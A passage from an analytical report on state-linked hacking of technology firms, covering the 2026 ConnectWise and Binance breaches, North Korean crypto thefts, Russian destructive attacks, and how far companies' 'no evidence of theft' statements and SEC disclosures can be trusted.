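ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers and says more than 100,000 of them use its platform. Its Cloud Backup application, formerly called SkyKick, has standing permissions like those Commvault's had. On 15 October 2026, between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, someone used the application's stolen credential to sign in to customers' tenants from a commercial hosting company's address. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) reports that the sign-ins went through the tenants in a fixed order, a few seconds apart, which Huntress took as a sign of an automated script.

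Microsoft and Huntress have published several counts, which measure different things.

| Count | What it measures | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2,250 tenants | Attempted sign-ins with ConnectWise applications' credentials | Microsoft |
| Nearly 1,000 tenants | Sign-in attempts that may not all be the same intruder's | Huntress |
| More than 300 tenants | Successful sign-ins among those nearly 1,000 | Huntress |
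| 162 tenants | Confirmed unauthorised access | Huntress |

At one tenant every four seconds, the intruder could have tried about 2,100 tenants in the time Huntress recorded. That is close to Microsoft's figure, so the two companies may have been describing the same sweep. An FBI notice, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), says that the breach "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants, but Microsoft reported only attempts. Huntress's larger counts are also uncertain, because iTnews ties the nearly 1,000 tenants to the attacker's address, while Help Net Security says the activity came from inside Microsoft's cloud and that Huntress had not established that the same operator was behind it.

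IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* makes clear that the rate of 2,900 attempts a minute was the peak of an earlier round of password guessing, although Infosecurity Magazine links it to the 2,250 tenants. In that round, between 10 and 14 October, the intruders made more than 151,000 guesses at 327 accounts in eight organisations, and none worked.

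The intruders did more than sign in. In one tenant, hours before the main sweep, they made another ConnectWise application a global administrator, the most powerful role there. Within about five minutes they had added new credentials to two other trusted applications, one of them Huntress's own. These would have worked until 2028, even after ConnectWise cancelled the stolen credential. Huntress removed the credential it found in its application. It also saw ConnectWise applications being given administrator roles in roughly 50 other organisations, but thought this was probably ConnectWise's own automation.

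Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, which it calls a "China-state aligned actor" and has tracked since 2021. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reports that ConnectWise's chief executive agreed, but he relied partly on Microsoft's analysis, so his statement is not independent confirmation. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation.

### What the AI agents did

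Storm-0940 used ARTEX, a free program released in July 2026 for testing a network's defences. ARTEX divides a plain-language instruction into tasks for several AI agents, which run on whatever language model the user connects. Microsoft said ARTEX sped up the search for weaknesses, the password guessing and the misuse of applications. In some attacks, the group gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack* reports that most of the group's attempts failed, though it gained lasting access at many organisations.

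The agents' contribution to the ConnectWise breach is harder to assess. Nobody has publicly explained how the intruders stole the application credentials, so it is unknown whether AI helped with the most important step. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes, but an ordinary script with the stolen credentials could have tried one tenant after another that quickly. The agents may have helped more inside the tenants, where the intruders had to work out which applications and roles to change.

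A person probably still chose the targets. In a separate campaign that began on 17 October, another China-linked group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, with a human operator giving instructions in Mandarin, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Criminals have also used ARTEX, so its presence is weak evidence of who is behind an attack.

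### What did the ConnectWise intruders want?

The best evidence comes from failed attempts. On the day of the sweep, someone using the same address tried to get into 16 organisations concerned with policy, national security, trade and critical minerals. Most did not use ConnectWise, so its application was not in their tenants. On the two previous days, someone had used that address to guess passwords at four law firms. These look like the targets of a government collecting intelligence, and the ConnectWise credentials seem to have been one of several ways the intruders tried to reach them.

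What the intruders took, if anything, is unknown. Huntress found no sign that they had opened email or files in the one tenant it examined in detail, but Microsoft doesn't record some kinds of reading by applications. ConnectWise has found no sign that anyone accessed its stored backups, but it can't see into its customers' tenants, so each customer has to investigate its own. The service began to return on 28 October.

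ConnectWise had already suffered a separate breach. In May 2025 it said that a state it did not name had affected "a very small number" of customers of ScreenConnect, its remote-control tool, according to SC Media's *Cyberattack on ConnectWise believed to be nation-state threat actor*. It did not say what the intruders took. In November 2026 unknown attackers took over ScreenConnect customers' systems, apparently through add-ons made by other companies. Cybernews' *IT firms and their clients hit* reports that ConnectWise found no evidence that its own infrastructure was breached. Nothing public connects these attacks to Storm-0940.

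### When the provider's own technology was a target

In September 2025 Google reported on a suspected Chinese group that used Brickstorm, the malware that Bloomberg's sources linked to the F5 breach. The victims included law firms, outsourcing companies, cloud software providers and technology companies. The intruders stayed an average of 393 days before anyone found them. Many companies delete their logs sooner than that, so Google often couldn't tell how the intruders got in.

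Google inferred from the choice of victims that the intruders targeted law firms mainly for information on US national security and international trade, cloud software providers for access to customers' systems or data, and technology companies for intellectual property that would help them find new zero-days. Google also saw them read the email of developers and system administrators, which supports the last two aims. They sometimes did this through an application with permission to open any mailbox.

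CrowdStrike also found that a group using Brickstorm had opened the mailboxes of employees who worked on subjects of interest to the Chinese government, and had probably used one victim's network to scout a government body in the Asia-Pacific region. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Warp Panda Targets North American Firms in Espionage Campaign* cites CISA's finding that intruders used Brickstorm to keep their access from at least April 2024 until September 2025.

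Brickstorm is the only one of these campaigns in which investigators named a technology supplier's own intellectual property as a likely target. Google expected the intruders to use it to find flaws, and did not suggest that they wanted to build a competing product. The public accounts of Cloud Hopper, the reseller campaign, Silk Typhoon, Commvault and the 2026 ConnectWise breach describe intruders seeking or obtaining credentials and access to customers. Providers may have lost code without noticing or disclosing it, particularly in Cloud Hopper, where the intruders were inside some of them for years.

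## What do states that want money or damage do to technology firms?

North Korean groups have broken into technology firms mostly to steal cryptocurrency, and Russian groups have broken into several to cause disruption in Ukraine. Often the intruders used the firm only to reach somebody else's money or communications. Neither goal normally requires a firm's designs or source code, though a few of these intruders copied, altered or published code.

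### From a supplier to a wallet

A blockchain is a public ledger that records who owns each unit of a cryptocurrency. Owners spend their units by signing a transaction with a secret key, which they keep in a wallet. Nobody can normally reverse a transaction once it is in the ledger, although the companies that issue some coins can freeze them. A thief who obtains valid signatures can therefore take the money within minutes. Exchanges, where people trade these currencies, keep some money in "hot" wallets connected to the internet and the rest in "cold" wallets, whose keys stay offline.

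The exchange Bybit managed a cold wallet through a website run by a supplier, Safe. Several people at Bybit had to sign each transfer from it. In February 2025 North Korean intruders got around this requirement without stealing any of the signers' keys.

They started with a Safe developer, who downloaded a malicious project onto a Mac on about 4 February. According to Safe, the intruders used stolen login tokens to enter its Amazon cloud account without passing two-step login. Elastic's *Bit ByBit* uses archived copies of Safe's website to show that, by 19 February, the page contained a script that could recognise a Bybit transaction and change it. The British security firm NCC Group explains that the site worked normally for everyone except Bybit.

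Bybit's wallet was a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, and it took its rules from a second program. On 21 February Bybit's signers approved what looked like a routine transfer but was an instruction to use the intruders' program instead. This let the intruders empty the wallet without any more signatures. They took about 400,000 ether, then worth about $1.5 billion, and removed the script from the website.

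The security firm Sygnia, which investigated the theft for Bybit, traced the attack to the systems of the wallet provider Safe and found no break-in at Bybit itself, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. The FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor.

The same group had used a similar method in 2024. It posed as a recruiter to infect the computer of an employee at Ginco, a Japanese maker of wallet software. It then altered a transaction requested by one of Ginco's customers, the exchange DMM Bitcoin, and took $308 million.

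The American company JumpCloud runs an identity system that also manages customers' computers. In June 2023 intruders tricked one of its employees with an email and then used its system to send commands to customers' machines. JumpCloud counted fewer than five affected customers and fewer than ten devices. Several security firms blamed North Korea, and Reuters reported that the intruders were targeting cryptocurrency companies. JumpCloud did not say whether the intruders had stolen any money. The intruders behind the 3CX and axios attacks apparently also wanted cryptocurrency.

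In March 2022, intruders robbed Ronin, a network built for the online game Axie Infinity, without going through an outside supplier. Five of Ronin's nine approving computers had to sign each withdrawal. The intruders obtained the keys of four that belonged to the game's maker, Sky Mavis, and got the fifth signature through a permission that Sky Mavis had forgotten to cancel. News reports traced the break-in to a fake job offer sent to an engineer. According to Fortune (2023), the intruders stole $625 million, and US officials blamed the North Korean group Lazarus and recovered nearly $30 million.

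### The Binance theft

The largest theft so far also involved a fake job. In June 2026 an engineer at Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, was looking for an AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. Binance replaced the computer and changed his credentials, but Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) reports that the intruders had already learned his role and his colleagues' names.

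In September the intruders invited a second engineer to interview for a job that did not exist, then asked him to download code onto his work computer as a test. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two engineers who worked on Binance's wallets. One of these held a token for launching programs on Binance's servers. On 29 October the intruders launched their own program, which apparently gained access to the service that signs Binance's transactions. They had that service authorise their smart contract to move money out of a hot wallet.

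Binance found no evidence that its private keys had leaked, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026). The intruders could sign with the victim's own machines, as at DigiNotar.

Thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance's wallets, most of it in around 20 minutes, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026). TRM, which traces cryptocurrency for investigators, reported that nearly $2.7 billion had been frozen by 30 October and that the thieves still held about $2.4 billion in currencies that no company can freeze. Binance promised to repay its users.

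The FBI blamed TraderTraitor two days after the theft. It also listed 628 addresses connected with the stolen money, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). Qazinform's *New clues emerge in $6.3 billion Binance hack investigation* reports that TRM had reached the same conclusion with "high confidence". Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026) reports that Donald Trump said afterwards that "we don't know if it's North Korea". North Korea rejected the accusation. The FBI's statement carries more weight than Trump's doubt, for which he gave no reason, but Binance has not finished its own investigation.

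### How much has North Korea stolen?

The tracing firm Chainalysis publishes yearly estimates. TRM has the most recent total for 2026.

| Year | Estimated theft | Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.7 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2023 | $660.5 million | Chainalysis |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2025 | At least $2.02 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | TRM |

Anyone can see on a blockchain that money has moved, but identifying who moved it takes judgement. Chainalysis first estimated that North Korea stole $1.0 billion in cryptocurrency in 2023, then lowered the figure after deciding that the country was probably not behind some large thefts. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) describes the firm's totals for all criminal income as lower bounds, which rise as it identifies more addresses linked to crime.

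The trackers agree much more closely on the amount stolen than on the number of thefts. The security firm CertiK counted $2.06 billion stolen in 2025, close to Chainalysis's figure. But CertiK's *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (2026) lists 79 incidents for that year alone, while TRM counts only 100 since 2017. The trackers differ on small thefts, which hardly affect the totals. Five thefts, from Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin, account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion TRM has counted since 2017.

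Before Binance, 2026 had looked like a quieter year. TRM counted $643 million stolen in the first half, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026). About 90 per cent of that was taken from KelpDAO ($292 million) and Drift ($285 million), two services that let people lend or trade cryptocurrency without a bank. In September, Euronews' *North Korean hackers suspected in €332.8m crypto heist* (2026) reported another large theft.

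The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026) cites Chainalysis's finding that the average loss per suspected North Korean attack rose from $50.65 million in 2021 to $185.65 million in 2026. But the rise may come entirely from one attack, on Binance. If Chainalysis's total for 2026 is near TRM's, there were about 40 attacks, and losses from the other 39 averaged roughly $27 million, less than the 2021 average.

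### Hired under false names

North Korea also earns money by having programmers take remote jobs at technology firms under stolen or borrowed identities. The employer sends a laptop to an American address, where an accomplice plugs it in and installs remote-control software. The programmer then works on it from China, Russia or North Korea, but appears to be connecting from an American home. People who lend their identities or accounts may keep 20 per cent of the earnings, according to DL News.

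Christina Chapman, who ran such a house in Arizona, pleaded guilty and was sentenced in July 2025 to eight and a half years in prison. Prosecutors said her scheme placed North Korean workers at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. In December 2024, prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans with earning at least $88 million over about six years through wages and extortion. Their managers allegedly told them to earn at least $10,000 a month each. Some copied their employers' source code or other confidential data and threatened to publish it unless the employer paid. When one employer refused, the worker posted its information online. None of the 14 has stood trial.

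The wages alone make the scheme worthwhile, so a worker may have no reason to steal anything until the employer is about to dismiss him. In January 2025 the FBI warned that such workers had copied whole code repositories to their own accounts. Some of those copies might count as core intellectual property, depending on how much of the product they contained. But in the extortion cases, the code was valuable to the workers because they could sell it back to an owner who feared its publication.

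CrowdStrike (2026) attributes 47 per cent of state "hands-on-keyboard" operations against technology firms between April 2025 and March 2026 to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group that specialises in these workers. In such operations, a person gives commands directly instead of leaving the work to malware, which hired programmers do as a routine part of their job. The figure comes from one company's own observations and does not measure how much anyone stole. CrowdStrike also attributes 65 per cent of all hands-on operations in the sector to criminals, so Famous Chollima accounted for at most about 16 per cent of the total.

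### Sony Pictures

On 24 November 2014, employees of the film studio Sony Pictures found a red skull on their screens. Intruders had copied large amounts of data and were wiping the studio's computers. Fortune reported that they erased 3,262 of Sony's 6,797 personal computers and 837 of its 1,555 servers. Over the following weeks, the intruders published executives' email, salaries, about 47,000 Social Security numbers, scripts and several unreleased films.

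The FBI blamed North Korea in December. The intruders had demanded that Sony withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un, and threatened cinemas that planned to show it. Their choice of material fits revenge and intimidation much better than a search for profit or film-making expertise. They gave the studio's unreleased films away, and a government seeking profit or expertise would have had little use for employees' salary data.

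### M.E.Doc, Viasat and Kyivstar

M.E.Doc is a Ukrainian accounting program that many companies in the country used to file their taxes. At least three of its updates between April and June 2017 contained a backdoor. The security firm ESET found that the backdoor collected each company's official registration number, so the intruders could have chosen individual victims, as the CCleaner intruders did.

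On 27 June they instead used their access to M.E.Doc's maker to send its customers NotPetya. The program spread by itself through company networks and scrambled the files on each computer. It demanded a ransom, but its makers could not restore the files. It spread through companies with offices in Ukraine, reaching the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and many others. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks.

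Intruders also attacked Viasat to reach customers of its satellite internet service. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, they used a badly configured VPN to enter the network that managed the service. They then sent tens of thousands of modems across Europe ordinary management commands that overwrote data the modems needed to connect. The attack cut off remote monitoring of some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia, and Britain said the main target was probably the Ukrainian military, which used the service.

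On 12 December 2023, intruders destroyed much of the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. They wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers and cut off about 24 million customers, many of them for days. The head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service told Reuters that the intruders had been inside since at least May and probably had full access from November. He blamed Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence unit charged over NotPetya.

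He also thought the intruders could have located phones and read text messages, but Kyivstar said it had found no leak of customers' data. If the intruders were collecting such data, they lost a valuable source by wiping the network. They may have decided the disruption mattered more, or expected to lose their access soon anyway.

### Nobitex's money and code

The clearest destructive attack on a technology firm since 2025 was against Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. On 18 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow took about $90 million from the exchange and sent it to addresses whose keys nobody is known to have. Many of the addresses contained insults to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Finding a key that produces an address with such a long chosen phrase would take an impossible amount of computing, so the group almost certainly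 destroyed the money.

Predatory Sparrow then published what it said was Nobitex's full source code. Israeli media and outside researchers often link the group to Israel, but Israel has not acknowledged any connection, so this may not be a state operation.

### Did source code or designs matter?

The strongest evidence that such intruders used a firm's source code comes from the M.E.Doc breach. ESET thought it very unlikely that the intruders could have hidden their malware so well in the program without its source code. This is plausible, but M.E.Doc was written for Microsoft's .NET system, whose compiled programs are fairly easy to turn back into readable code, so the intruders could perhaps have worked from the copy that every customer received.

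Safe publishes its wallet's code, so the Bybit intruders could study it without having to steal it. At Viasat, the intruders needed to know how to manage the modems, and no public evidence shows that they took designs.

North Korean workers have also altered code to steal money directly. In June 2025 US prosecutors charged four North Koreans over thefts from companies where they had found jobs under false identities. One allegedly changed the code of two of his employer's smart contracts in March 2022 and took cryptocurrency worth about $740,000. His employer had given him the permission he needed to edit the code.

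### Can one group want both money and secrets?

The strongest evidence that state hackers can fund espionage through extortion comes from the North Korean group Andariel. In July 2024 US prosecutors charged an alleged member, Rim Jong Hyok, with extorting ransoms from American hospitals and using the money to rent servers for espionage. The group allegedly took more than 30 gigabytes of data from an American defence contractor, including technical information about materials used in military aircraft and satellites, much of it dating from 2010 or earlier.

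Workers hired under false names can also gain access to secrets. In another case announced in June 2025, prosecutors said someone abroad had used a worker's company laptop to open files at a California defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. Some of the files were under US arms-export controls. The public charges don't show whether the person had been told to find those files or had looked through whatever was available.

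It is unclear whether the people who rob cryptocurrency exchanges also steal weapons designs. Help Net Security describes fake job offers sent in 2025 to three defence companies in Central and Southeastern Europe, some of them involved in drones. More offers followed in 2026, aimed mostly at the defence sector. Researchers attribute these offers to Lazarus, and many also count TraderTraitor as part of Lazarus. Financial Express' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026) quotes a 2019 US Treasury statement that Lazarus carries out espionage, data theft, robberies and destructive attacks. But Lazarus is a loose label for several North Korean teams, which may share methods and tools but follow different orders. Even the FBI's narrower label, TraderTraitor, does not establish that the same people robbed Bybit and Binance, as IBTimes UK points out.

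## How far can “no evidence of theft” be trusted?

A company that reports no evidence of theft may have lost nothing, or it may have kept too few records to tell. The statement is most trustworthy when the company recorded who opened which files, has records covering the whole intrusion and explains how it searched them. Few companies publish enough for outsiders to check this. US regulators have also penalised companies for telling investors less about a breach than they knew.

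### What the records can show

Login records show which account signed in, when and from what address, but not whether the account's owner was the one using it. File-access logs list the files each account opened. On a busy system these logs grow very large, so companies often record only some events, or store logs that no one reads.

Even a complete log may not show whether an intruder copied a file. To display a document, the server has to send its contents to the employee's computer. An intruder can save those contents or photograph the screen, and the server may record only that somebody opened the document. Some systems log viewing and downloading separately, but both send the contents out of the server.

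Investigators can also look at how much data left the network. The 6.5 terabytes that APT1 took from one organisation in ten months comes to about 21 gigabytes a day, which would stand out at many companies if they measured outbound traffic. A signing key is only a few kilobytes, smaller than an ordinary web page, so its theft would not stand out. Companies also can't measure traffic outside their own networks. When intruders copy mail from a cloud service, the data goes directly from the provider's servers to the intruders' servers, bypassing the customer's network.

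In the 2023 theft of government email from Microsoft's cloud, what investigators could establish depended on which logs existed. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because that date relied on logs normally kept for 30 days. Microsoft first told the US Commerce Department that 21 June was the date the intruders accessed and copied its data, but logs later showed access from 6 June. The British victims lacked the detailed mailbox logs, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had trouble checking what Microsoft said about earlier activity. The number of emails taken from the British victims is unknown.

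Investigators sometimes find better evidence on machines the intruders used. US officials obtained a copy of the disk from a server that the intruders had rented from an American company, and it led the State Department to another hacked account. After Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so any new token with that key's signature had to be a forgery. Most victims can't distinguish the intruder from the real user as reliably, because a stolen password usually still works for its owner.

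### What the usual phrases mean

"Accessed" usually means that the intruders reached the data, and leaves open whether they copied it. "Viewed" suggests that they only looked at it on a screen, but the company may be unable to tell viewing from copying. "Exfiltrated" and "downloaded" mean that they took it. A company that writes "accessed and potentially exfiltrated" probably doesn't know whether the intruders took the data.

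A company may say "no evidence" after searching good records, after searching poor ones, or when it has barely started looking. "Limited" has no fixed meaning, and companies often use it without giving a total for comparison.

Mimecast, the email-filtering company whose certificate the SolarWinds intruders obtained, used several of these phrases in 2021. Holland & Knight's *Undeterred by the SolarWinds Storm* (2024) describes how its disclosures expanded. Two weeks after disclosing the loss of the certificate, Mimecast added that the intruders had accessed, and potentially exfiltrated, encrypted credentials. On 16 March it disclosed that they had also taken source code. Dark Reading's *Mimecast Says SolarWinds Attackers Accessed Its Source Code Repositories* describes the March disclosure as at least the third update.

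Mimecast (2021) described the loss as "a limited number of our source code repositories" and said it had found no evidence that the intruders had modified any code. It also said the stolen code was not enough to build or run any part of its service. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the intruders had taken 58 per cent of the code for one component, 50 per cent of the code for logging in to Microsoft 365, and 76 per cent of the code that made Mimecast work with Microsoft 365. Both accounts can be true, because a program may not run with a quarter of its code missing. But most readers would take "limited" to mean a much smaller theft, and the Microsoft 365 code could have helped someone looking for a way into customers' mail.

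### The four settlements of October 2024

On 22 October 2024 the SEC announced settlements with Mimecast and three other companies affected by the SolarWinds campaign. National Law Review's *Four Companies Settle Allegations of Deceptive Cyber Disclosures with SEC* (2024) lists the penalties, and Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from Recent SEC Cybersecurity Enforcement Actions* summarises what the SEC said each company did wrong.

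| Company | What it told investors | What it left out | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys (IT services) | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk | Two intrusions, in which intruders took gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya (business communications) | Intruders had accessed a limited number of emails | They had also accessed 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point (security products) | It described intrusions only in general terms | The SolarWinds intrusion it knew about | $995,000 |
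| Mimecast | Intruders had taken some code and accessed encrypted credentials | Which code they took, and that the credentials belonged to about 31,000 customers | $990,000 |

The case against Unisys is the clearest, because the company had evidence of theft but wrote as though theft were only a possibility. The SEC also faulted the company's procedures for reporting breaches to the people who wrote its filings.

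Avaya did not know everything the intruders had seen. Debevoise & Plimpton's *SEC Charges Four Companies for Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (2024) reports that Avaya could recover and review only 44 of the 145 files. Some of those 44 held confidential material, such as security procedures and passwords, and the contents of the other 101 are unknown. Avaya learned of this break-in from an outside service provider. Holland & Knight quote its filing as saying there was "no current evidence of unauthorized access to our other internal systems". That may have been literally true, since the files were in an outside cloud service, but an investor would have concluded that the intruders had seen only email.

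The SEC penalised Check Point for failing to update its description of the risk of intrusions. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies Impacted by Data Breach with Misleading Cyber Disclosures* explains that the company used the same general wording before and after the breach. Check Point told The Record that it had investigated and found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data, code or other sensitive information. The settlement concerned the outdated wording, so it is no reason to think that Check Point hid a theft.

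The SEC argued that investors needed to know about these breaches because all four companies sold technology to large businesses and governments, which might switch to other suppliers. Two of the five commissioners dissented because they thought the majority was judging the companies with hindsight and penalising them for leaving out details that investors didn't need. The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested either view.

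### The explanation Microsoft left uncorrected

After the 2023 email theft, Microsoft made the opposite mistake of claiming to know more than it did. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), published on 6 September, reported that a system for signing login tokens had crashed in April 2021, and that the resulting snapshot of its memory had accidentally included the signing key. The snapshot then moved to a less protected network, where the intruders could have reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs showing the theft, because it kept logs for only a limited time, but called this the most probable way the intruders had obtained the key.

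Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had not found any snapshot containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board this in November 2023 but did not correct the post. It also told the board that the errors were "not material". When the board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose legally privileged information. It published a correction on 12 March 2024, more than six months after the original post and just before the board finished its review.

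The board disagreed that the errors were immaterial. Customers who believed the post would have thought Microsoft had found the weakness and fixed it. If Microsoft doesn't know how the intruders obtained the key, it can't be sure they couldn't do it again. The correction kept a looser version of the theory as Microsoft's leading hypothesis, in which the key left the secure system through mistakes and the intruders then found it using the engineer's account. That may be right, but the board saw no evidence that the key had left the secure system in this way.

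### Deadlines and early mistakes

Since December 2023 the SEC has required listed American companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The report goes under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, according to BCLP's *The SEC is watching* (2024). The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the attack and its likely effect on the business. If it doesn't know something yet, it must say so and file an amendment later. The settlements did not rely on this rule because the companies' conduct came before it, according to Husch Blackwell's *SEC Charges Public Companies with Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (2024).

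The deadline runs from the company's decision, not from the break-in, though the company cannot unreasonably delay that decision. The US attorney general can delay the report for up to 30 days if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety, then for another 30 days and, in extraordinary national security cases, a further 60. F5 used this rule to delay announcing the theft of its code. A company may never have to report a theft that matters little to investors, even if it matters a great deal to an intelligence service.

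Four days is rarely enough to find out what intruders took, so companies have good reason to be cautious in their first statements. Exaggeration can do harm too, and so can a wrong guess about the method. In 2023, Microsoft's early advice led the NCSC to suspect that the intruders were stealing login tokens from people's devices, particularly iPhones and iPads. The NCSC spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, but the theory was wrong. Waiting for certainty also has drawbacks. Microsoft was reluctant to share data with CISA until it knew more, while CISA was trying to reconstruct the attack without the stolen key.

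In the SEC's case against SolarWinds, the judge took into account that the company had only just begun investigating when it first announced the attack. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security in October 2023, accusing them of overstating the company's security before the attack and playing down the attack afterwards. National Law Review's *SEC Fines Four Companies for SolarWinds-Related Cyber Incident Disclosure Failures* (2024) notes that the judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024. These included the claims about the first announcement, which SolarWinds made two days after learning that intruders had tampered with its software. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so the remaining claim, about the security statement on SolarWinds' website, never went to trial.

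### How much should finding nothing change the odds?

Suppose that, before checking the logs, an investigator puts the chance of theft at 50 per cent and the chance that the logs would reveal a theft at 60 per cent. Out of 100 companies breached in this way, intruders would steal from 50, and the logs would reveal 30 of those thefts. The other 70 companies would find no evidence of theft, although intruders had stolen from 20 of them. The chance of theft at a company that finds no evidence is therefore 20 in 70, or 29 per cent.

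The general formula, where *p* is the chance of theft beforehand and *d* is the chance that the logs would reveal one, is:

Chance of theft after finding nothing = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The chance that a theft occurred is still 44 per cent if the logs would reveal only 20 per cent of thefts, but it falls to 9 per cent if they would reveal 90 per cent. The formula assumes that the logs never indicate a theft that didn't happen.

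The chance that theft occurred also depends on how likely it was before anyone checked the logs. If intruders spent months in the system that held what they wanted, that starting estimate might be 80 per cent. Finding no sign of theft in logs that would reveal 60 per cent of thefts would then lower it only to 62 per cent.

Investigators can miss a theft if the logs from that time have already been deleted. In the Brickstorm campaign, intruders stayed for an average of 393 days before anyone found them. If a company keeps its logs for 90 days, and the intruders were equally likely to steal on any day of a stay that long, the logs cover only 23 per cent of the possible dates. Even if those logs recorded every theft in that period, finding none would lower an initial 50 per cent estimate of the chance of theft only to about 44 per cent.

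Outsiders also depend on the company to report what it finds. If its logs would reveal 60 per cent of thefts, and it would disclose 80 per cent of those it found, outsiders would hear of only 48 per cent of all thefts. A statement that it found nothing would then leave a 34 per cent chance of theft instead of 29 per cent. Nobody has measured how often companies withhold such findings, though the Unisys case shows that it happens.

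The chance of detection also depends on what the intruders wanted. A company that monitors its outgoing traffic might well notice several terabytes of designs leaving, but it could easily miss a signing key. For a key, *d* may be close to zero, and finding no evidence of theft then hardly changes the odds that it was stolen.

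## How often was core intellectual property taken?

Intruders took substantial source code or designs in about a third of the 34 intrusions compared below, and may have done so in up to three-fifths. The range is wide because many companies couldn't tell what they had lost, or didn't say. Only one case involves a claim that intruders took a complete code base, and the group that made the claim wanted to damage the company rather than compete with it.

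These 34 intrusions were selected, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for state intrusions in general. Each has enough published about it to compare what the intruders wanted with what they took. The set also deliberately includes very different kinds of intrusion, from wiretaps to cryptocurrency theft, so its proportions partly reflect that choice.

### The cases

Each row covers one operation against one firm, or against a group of firms if no public account describes their breaches separately. The year is when the main public account appeared. Some entries under "taken" are allegations or estimates.

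In the last column, "yes" means the intruders took a complete code base or design. "In part" means they took a substantial portion, but clearly not the whole product, and "at least in part" means nobody has published how much they took. "Unknown" means they looked for or could reach code or designs, but outsiders can't tell whether they copied any. "No" means the published losses consist of things other than code or designs.

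| Year | Firm | State blamed, and by whom | Sought | Taken | Core intellectual property? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Vodafone Greece | US; Greek warrant for a CIA officer | Greek leaders' calls | Calls on about 100 phones | No |
| 2010 | Google | China; secondhand, in a US cable | Activists' mail | Unspecified property; reportedly login code | At least in part |
| 2011 | RSA | China; Google and the press | Access to customers | Login seeds | No |
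| 2011 | DigiNotar | Iran; suspected, never formally accused | Iranians' Gmail | No copying shown; intruders used its keys on its own servers | No |
| 2014 | Huawei | US; the NSA's own files | Military ties; ways into its products | Customer list, training material | Unknown |
| 2015 | Gemalto | US and UK; their own files | SIM keys | SIM keys, number unclear | No |
| 2015 | Kaspersky | Israel; the press | Research and investigations | Unspecified property | Unknown |
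| 2015 | Juniper | China; the press | Customers' traffic | Nothing confirmed | Unknown |
| 2017 | Yahoo | Russia; US prosecutors | Chosen users' mail | User database, cookie code | In part |
| 2017 | Trimble | China; researchers, not prosecutors | Commercial advantage | Hundreds of files | At least in part |
| 2017 | Piriform (CCleaner) | China; security firms, tentatively | Access to chosen companies | No code reported | Unknown |
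| 2018 | IT providers (Cloud Hopper) | China; US and UK | Clients' data | Credentials, clients' files | Unknown |
| 2019 | ASUS | China; Mandiant, from one later tool | Several hundred chosen computers | No copying shown; intruders signed malware as ASUS | No |
| 2020 | Video game makers | China; Mandiant | Signing keys, game money | Signing keys, game code | At least in part |
| 2020 | Taiwanese chip companies | China; CyCraft | Chip designs, code | Not published | Unknown |
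| 2020 | FireEye | Russia; US government | Data on government customers | Testing tools | In part |
| 2020 | SolarWinds | Russia; US government | Access to customers | Nothing confirmed; moved files may have held code | Unknown |
| 2021 | Microsoft | Russia; US government | Passwords and keys | Parts of three products' code | In part |
| 2021 | Mimecast | Russia; US government, for the wider campaign | Customers' mail | Certificate key, much of some components' code | In part |
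| 2022 | Technology and manufacturing firms (CuckooBees) | China; Cybereason | Designs and production data | Blueprints, formulas, production data | At least in part |
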